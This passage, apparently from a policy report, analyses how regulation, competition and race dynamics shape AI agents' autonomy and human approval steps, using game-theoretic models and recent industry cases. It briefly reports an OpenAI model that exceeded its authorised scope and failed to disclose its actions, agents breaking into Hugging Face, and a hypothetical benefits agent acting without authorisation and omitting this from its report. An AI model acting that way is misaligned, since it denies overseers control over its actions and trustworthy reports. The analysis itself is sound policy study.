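China has restricted a specific agent more directly. In March 2026, according to press reports, the authorities, citing security, warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own machine and can access files, email and other programs.

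If staff obeyed the warning, the agent could do nothing in those offices. The warning set no autonomy level and would have covered even an agent whose user approved every step. It came two months before China published its national framework for agents, so the framework cannot have caused it. Security concerns are enough to explain it, since a cautious bank might have banned the software without being told to. Some local governments were offering subsidies to companies that built on OpenClaw around the same time, so the warning did not amount to a national policy against autonomous agents.

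### Federal inventories and 3.4 million users

American agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which could show whether safeguards change what they deploy. The first results came in December 2024, under an earlier White House memorandum. Agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and identified 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. They were supposed to apply the required safeguards to those uses by the start of that month or stop using the systems, but roughly 200 of the 227 received extensions of up to a year. To get an extension, an agency had to explain why it could not comply in time and how it would limit the risk in the meantime.

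Agencies took the rule seriously enough to ask for extensions, but most of the systems kept running without the full safeguards. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the second deadline, which fell in April 2026, it found a mixture of compliance, reclassification and unfinished work. A waiver under the current rules is similarly ambiguous, because the agency has to justify it but the system then runs without the safeguard. Inventories count uses, so a benefits agent may remain a single entry even if it goes from drafting rejections to sending them.

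Meanwhile, use has grown quickly. GSA's deals with AI companies, some costing an agency $1 for the first year, had over 3.4 million users across government in May 2026, an official said in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. The federal government has about two million civilian employees outside the postal service, so the figure presumably includes the military or counts some people more than once.

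The official gave no figure for agents, and most of these people may only be asking a chatbot questions. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of business customers who used ChatGPT or Codex in a four-week period used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of individual users. At those rates, 3.4 million people would include anywhere from under 34,000 to about 590,000 agent users. The actual number in government may well fall outside that range, because many offices restrict what software can access.

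Better records would help, but agencies don't have to keep every record. FedScoop reported that the National Archives told agencies they must keep AI results they rely on for decisions but can discard material used only for personal convenience, such as unused query results. An agency would therefore have to keep the benefits agent's decisions, but not necessarily a record of everything the agent tried before reaching them.

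### Which effects the evidence supports

The evidence that rules changed agents' autonomy is strongest where a regulator or buyer directly controlled access, as California did with Cruise's cars and the Pentagon did with Claude. The Pentagon's terms also widened the permitted uses of other developers' models, and in Utah's prescription trial, autonomy clearly rose because a regulator allowed it. ByteDance and Alibaba's withdrawal of humanlike agents just before China's binding rules took effect also fits, although those agents mostly provided companionship. Competition law also kept Siri AI off European iPhones.

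Data protection law may keep some European benefit and credit decisions at level 4, because the law is binding, old and well known, and courts have enforced it. But agencies may instead keep a caseworker involved because they don't trust the software. China's warning about OpenClaw probably reduced its use in state offices, and the federal safeguards probably led some agencies to test systems they wouldn't otherwise have tested. Nobody has published a comparison that would show whether the rules had these effects.

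Claims that the AI Act has already made high-risk agents less autonomous, or held back their deployment, are so far unsupported. Its high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so any effect before then would have to come from companies preparing early. The claim that voluntary frameworks such as Singapore's have lowered autonomy is also unsupported. A company that follows one may have chosen the same checkpoints without it, and the largest recorded change in approvals, Anthropic's new default, gave agents more autonomy.

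## How does competition between developers weaken these rules, and what could counter it?

Some users of coding agents switch off permission prompts when they can, and a vendor that requires approval may lose them to one that doesn't. Vendors of agents that handle benefits claims have the same worry, because an agency with a backlog can decide more claims if no caseworker has to sign them.

### Two vendors and one approval step

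Suppose two vendors sell agents that decide benefit claims, and each chooses whether its agent stops for a caseworker's approval before rejecting anyone. If both keep the approval step, each earns $10 million a year. If only one drops it, that vendor attracts the agencies that want to save on staff and earns $14 million, while its rival earns $4 million. If both drop it, neither has an advantage and both handle more complaints, so each earns $7 million.

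| Profit in $ millions (first vendor, second vendor) | Second vendor keeps approval | Second vendor drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor keeps approval | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| First vendor drops approval | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

The first vendor does better by dropping approval whatever its rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival keeps approval, and 7 instead of 4 if the rival drops it. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop approval and earn 7, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Claimants don't appear in the table, so wrongful rejections affect the outcome only if they cost the vendors money.

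A vendor gains $4 million by dropping approval if its rival keeps it, and $3 million if its rival has dropped it. Both vendors will therefore keep approval if the expected penalty for dropping it exceeds $4 million, but only one will if the penalty is between $3 million and $4 million. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, so with a 20% chance the fine has to exceed $20 million. That is more than a vendor earns in its best year, and a small vendor might go bankrupt before paying it. If better logs and surprise tests raised the chance of detection to 50%, a fine just above $8 million would be enough.

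New York's RAISE Act doesn't regulate autonomy itself, so a vendor could drop the approval step without breaching it, but its fines give an idea of how large penalties might be. The maximum first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which the Act starts to apply. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine would be at most $200,000, which would deter only violations worth less than that to the vendor. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against the bill, and she negotiated the lower amounts before signing it. She was also bringing the Act closer to California's law, which has the same $1 million limit, so lobbying may not fully explain the reduction.

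Restraint is easier to sustain than in the single-round game, because real vendors compete year after year. Suppose each keeps approval for as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other has. A vendor that drops approval first earns 14 for one year and 7 a year after that, compared with 10 a year if it keeps approval. If it values next year's profit at δ times this year's, keeping approval is at least as profitable when 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 7δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 4/7, or about 0.57. An established company's δ is normally much higher than that. But if the rival takes three years to notice, δ has to be at least 0.83, and a start-up that may not survive three years could easily have a lower δ.

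### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the first team to build a powerful AI wins, whereas in the market for benefits agents the second-best vendor still earns something. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

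A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, so the race depends mainly on how many precautions each team skips.

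If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se to the team, the difference in value between its own success and a rival's. But the team also adds risk in the cases it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n because each of the n teams wins equally often. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

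The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these disaster risks when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, except when skill matters greatly and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Reducing enmity between teams helps in every case. With five teams and no information, halving enmity lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

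More surprisingly, information about rivals' capabilities also increases the risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead, so the winner is unsafe when the lead is narrow. On this model, publishing detailed comparisons of developers' progress could do harm.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety always slows a team down, each team chooses only once, and no regulator, customer or court intervenes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, adds that setting every firm's payoff from a disaster to zero amounts to assuming that the disaster hurts them all equally. These assumptions don't describe benefits agents well. Many vendors can sell one, and a bad vendor can lose its contracts. But a wrongful rejection hurts the claimant,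 not the vendor, whereas a team in the model suffers from its own disaster. The vendor therefore has less reason to be careful than a team in the model.

### When rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, both race. If it is high, only restraint is stable. The leader then pauses at a chosen distance above the safety threshold until safety or its rival catches up, and tied firms may pause together. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

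Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The two models differ on secrecy because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt a team to cut corners. Firms that can respond to each other need to see what their rivals are doing. The model with responses seems closer to how AI companies behave, since they watch each other's releases and change their plans, and that model supports making their internal capabilities more visible.

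A failure in anything the benefits agency buys is unlikely to end a vendor's profits forever. Thousands of wrongly refused claims would leave both vendors in business, so this is the low-risk case, in which both race. Fudenberg and Koh's result is therefore more encouraging for preventing catastrophes than for preventing ordinary mistakes. But the theory is unsettled even for catastrophes. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared disaster would be, because they lose so much by coming second.

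### Promises that depend on competitors

Developers' safety policies cover catastrophic risk rather than caseworkers' signatures, but they are a direct test of whether companies weaken their commitments when keeping them could mean losing their competitive position.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked the safeguards its policy required. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.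 Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of what others do from measures it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to take alone.

An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on what rivals do. The first applies if Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such a case, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay if necessary. If one competitor has found a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay. None of these commitments covers a close race against a careless rival, where the race model predicts the most danger, though Anthropic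 says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

The change also had other causes. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work and that its lead author had pushed for the revision for about a year. Anthropic loosened the promise in anticipation of competitive pressure. It says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, has not yet arisen.

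Other developers had similar clauses earlier. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Each clause is reasonable for the company that wrote it, but if every developer's precautions depend on its rivals', one careless company can lead all of them to weaken their precautions.

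### Faster releases and lobbying

Competition may also shorten testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, while a tester of GPT-4 had been given six months. Faster automated tests could explain part of the change, but some dangerous behaviour appears only after testers have worked with a model for weeks. The defence contracts are clearer evidence of competition's effect, because OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted broader terms than Anthropic would.

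Lobbying against rules is not in itself evidence of a race, because a monopolist would dislike fines too. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investor Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, opposes state AI laws. Yet in the two-vendor game, both vendors should welcome a law that binds them equally, because it would raise their profits from 7 to 10. Companies that fight such a law presumably expect it to cost them more than it saves, or expect to win the race without it.

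Anthropic's lobbying fits the game better, since it supported California's SB 53 and has sent Congress a draft bill with federal rules. But thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy, that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on the internal use of its models. If Calvin is right, making promises enforceable has led Anthropic to promise less in the document that the law covers.

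### OpenAI gives up a launch

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch the model in October and put it into ChatGPT and Codex. Its decision goes against the expectation that a developer under enough competitive pressure will release a finished model even if it sometimes exceeds its authority.

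Astra's faults concerned its autonomy. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, safety chief Saachi Jain said the model was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. But it did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. A benefits agent with these faults might finish more claims, partly by contacting employers without authorisation, and then omit those contacts from its report.

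After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August under stricter requirements. OpenAI probably had commercial reasons to meet its safety standard, because another incident would have badly damaged trust in the company and an agent that misreports its own work is a bad product. The delay was also short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The episode is good evidence that a developer will accept a delay of a month or so, but weak evidence about whether one would accept a delay of a year.

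Anthropic also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company announced the delay on 30 November and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real competitive disadvantage.

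### Microsoft's draft code and customers who want control

Microsoft has gone further, at least in its written rules. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires models to accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and forbids them from expanding a task beyond what someone has authorised. A model that cannot finish a task without breaking a rule must fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that business customers can adjust a model's behaviour but cannot override these requirements.

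That would matter in the two-vendor game, because a benefits agency could not pay Microsoft to remove the limits. However, it would not guarantee that a caseworker signs off on rejections, because an agency could bring them within its agent's scope by authorising the agent to reject claims unattended.

Microsoft, which has published a "Humanist AI" code of conduct, says it would give up some capability, generality or autonomy to preserve human control. It hasn't yet trained any model on the code, which it plans to revise before using it from 2027, and so far it has lost no sales because of the code. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* points out that the practical test is whether the limits survive competitive pressure.

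Customers can counter the race directly by paying for control. If dropping approval cost a vendor more than $4 million in lost contracts, the loss would have the same effect as an expected fine of that size, without an inspector having to catch anyone. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval*, some developers wanted agents whose actions they could limit, observe or reverse, which suggests that some demand exists. But those developers suffer from their own agents' mistakes, while a benefits agency mostly does not, so its demand for reliability may be weaker.

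### Competition between states

Governments also compete, mainly because they fear that companies will leave or that another country will get ahead. How much reason a company has to leave depends on what triggers a rule. The AI Act applies to systems sold or used in the European Union wherever their developer is based, so a company cannot escape it by moving abroad. The company can still withhold a product from the EU, as Apple did with Siri AI under a different law, and Europeans then get it late or not at all. A rule triggered by where a company trains its models gives it more reason to move. The cost of compliance was among the official reasons for the EU's Digital Omnibus.

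In the United States the second fear prevails. President Trump justified his December 2025 order against state AI laws as a way to sustain American dominance in AI. In September 2026 he ruled out slowing development, according to *Trump, US Tech Giants Sign Pact to Stop AI from Going Rogue*, an article in the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News that drew on agency reports.

Whether a delay would let China catch up depends partly on its length. Mathur reports that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, even if every American company delayed equally and China did not slow down. One such delay would leave American companies ahead, but four in a row could erase a six-month lead.

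This arithmetic concerns training frontier models, but people make the same argument against rules on how agencies and companies use those models. Requiring a caseworker in Ohio to sign every rejection would hardly affect how fast anyone trains the next model, though it might slightly reduce developers' revenue. China is also drafting a mandatory standard for agents, so an American rule of this kind would not obviously be stricter than China's.

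Some researchers doubt that racing is in a country's interest, even at the frontier. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competition between states only looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Racing makes disasters more likely and gives the opponent more reason to race, so a government that counts both effects may do better by holding back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. These arguments will not persuade governments that think a disaster is very unlikely.

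### A common legal floor

The most direct remedy is a law that sets the same minimum requirements for every vendor in a market. If the law required approval before a rejection, neither vendor in the game could gain by dropping the approval step. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed minimum requirements for frontier models, with mandatory risk assessments and tests by agencies or licensed third parties. Mathur reports that the proposal would let regulators block a release, or even internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable.

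A minimum standard works only if someone can check compliance and the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. It fails if violations are rarely detected, or if an agency can comply by having people sign files they haven't read. A federal standard can also prevent states from requiring more. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have displaced much state law, and thezvi thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Letting states set stricter rules would avoid this problem, but companies would then have less reason to support the federal standard.

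### Do rules protect the largest companies?

Critics object that large companies ask for regulation because their smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about Silicon Valley incumbents. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it.

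The economics behind the objection are sound. If compliance costs $2 million a year, it takes 0.4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 20% at one that earns $10 million. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% for European visitors but tended to keep the largest, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Most of that effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it persisted in advertising.

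The usual reply is to exempt small companies, at least from the heaviest duties, as California and New York do. In its scaling policy, Anthropic asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. According to a commentary in Lawfare, Amodei repeatedly makes the same point about companies away from the frontier. An exemption answers most of the objection for frontier models, because few small companies can afford to train one. Slowing the race also doesn't have to keep the current leader ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of restraint, the leader pauses until the follower catches up.

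Exempting small vendors works badly for benefits agents, though, because a vendor with 20 employees can sell an agent that wrongly refuses as many claims as a large company's agent. A government that wants small vendors in this market would have to lower their compliance costs instead, for instance by paying for test claims and secure test facilities that any vendor could use.

### Mutual commitments

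Developers could instead promise restraint on condition that their rivals do the same. In the two-vendor game, a reliable promise of this kind means that neither vendor can earn 14 while the other earns 4. Either both show restraint and earn 10 each, or neither does and they earn 7 each, so both prefer restraint.

The promise has to be specific, and each side has to be able to check the other. Anthropic's conditional commitments meet neither condition, because the company itself judges whether it has "strong evidence" about its competitors and admits that it will often lack the information to know. Independent evaluators could help. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), Amodei has proposed that every frontier company give them lasting, employee-like access, and says Anthropic will do so with desks, badges and laptops.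 This would address the secrecy that Fudenberg and Koh identify, but only if evaluators are allowed to reveal enough for rivals to trust the result without disclosing trade secrets.

On 29 September 2026, six companies made the same promises in a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could make audits more common, but it does not commit the companies to slow down. Because there is no fine for breaking a voluntary promise, the accord changes the companies' incentives only if breaking it in public is embarrassing enough.

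### Antitrust clearance

Competitors who agree to slow down may also violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Act may prohibit. The law on joint research gives only partial protection. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings less safe.

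Amodei has therefore asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver.

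The antitrust risk of cooperation between developers depends largely on what they want to discuss. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Vendors could probably warn each other in the same way about a trick that gets an agent past its approval checkpoint. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates. Companies considering such agreements can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it says whether it would challenge a specific plan. Whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection was still an open question in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to contributors.

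Enforcers have reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In the two-vendor game, if the vendors agree to keep the approval step, each earns $3 million more than if both drop it, and the agencies pay for the caseworkers. A price-fixing cartel likewise profits at its customers' expense. The agreement is worthwhile only if claimants gain more than the agencies lose, and the vendors should not be the ones to judge that. Clearance therefore suits the exchange of safety information, while the decision to keep a costly approval step should be made in a law or a purchase contract.

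### Public buyers acting together

Benefits agencies could agree to buy only agents with an approval step that the supplier cannot remove. If these agencies made up enough of the market, a vendor that dropped the step would lose more than the $4 million it hoped to gain. The GovAI Coalition's shared contract template could include this condition.

Joint standards require many buyers to keep to them when budgets are tight. Each agency would save money by quietly accepting the faster agent while the others kept up the pressure, so the buyers face a prisoner's dilemma too. Suppliers can also resist, as they did with GSA's clause. Joint standards are most likely to last when they cost little, as with common log formats and notice of model changes. A legislature or finance ministry would probably have to make approval steps binding and pay for the caseworkers.

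### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market for regulation. A government would set the outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the market would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. For example, the government might require that fewer than 1% of rejections by benefits agents be wrong, and one regulator might rely on sampling while another required a checkpoint.

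Private regulators could hire technical staff at market salaries and revise their methods faster than a legislature could. But the government must be able to measure the outcome to tell a good regulator from a lenient one. It can measure wrongful rejections if someone reopens a random sample of cases. The absence of a catastrophe so far is a poor measure, because even a careless regulator would meet that standard until a catastrophe happened.

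Vendors would also look for the most lenient regulator, the problem Duflo and colleagues found with auditors in Gujarat. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled such a market and found that paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour works badly, because companies adapt to how closely regulators look and regulators stop improving their methods. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding payment when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The government would then have to repeat some inspections itself, so it would still need its own experts.

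### International agreement

National remedies don't bind a foreign developer that trains its models at home and doesn't sell them abroad. Amodei wants the United States and its allies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, so that Chinese companies don't speed up while American ones slow down. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed a letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI.

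Those tools matter because neither side would trust a promise it could not verify. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector outside the building cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving an old one. The lag that makes restraint difficult between companies is probably longer between rival states. Both governments would also have to want an agreement, and Trump has rejected a slowdown. Al-Ahed News reports that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents. It could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't limit what either builds.

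An agreement on agents that handle benefits is much less urgent. Each works within one country's system, so that country's legislature can require every vendor that sells there to get approval, whatever other countries do.
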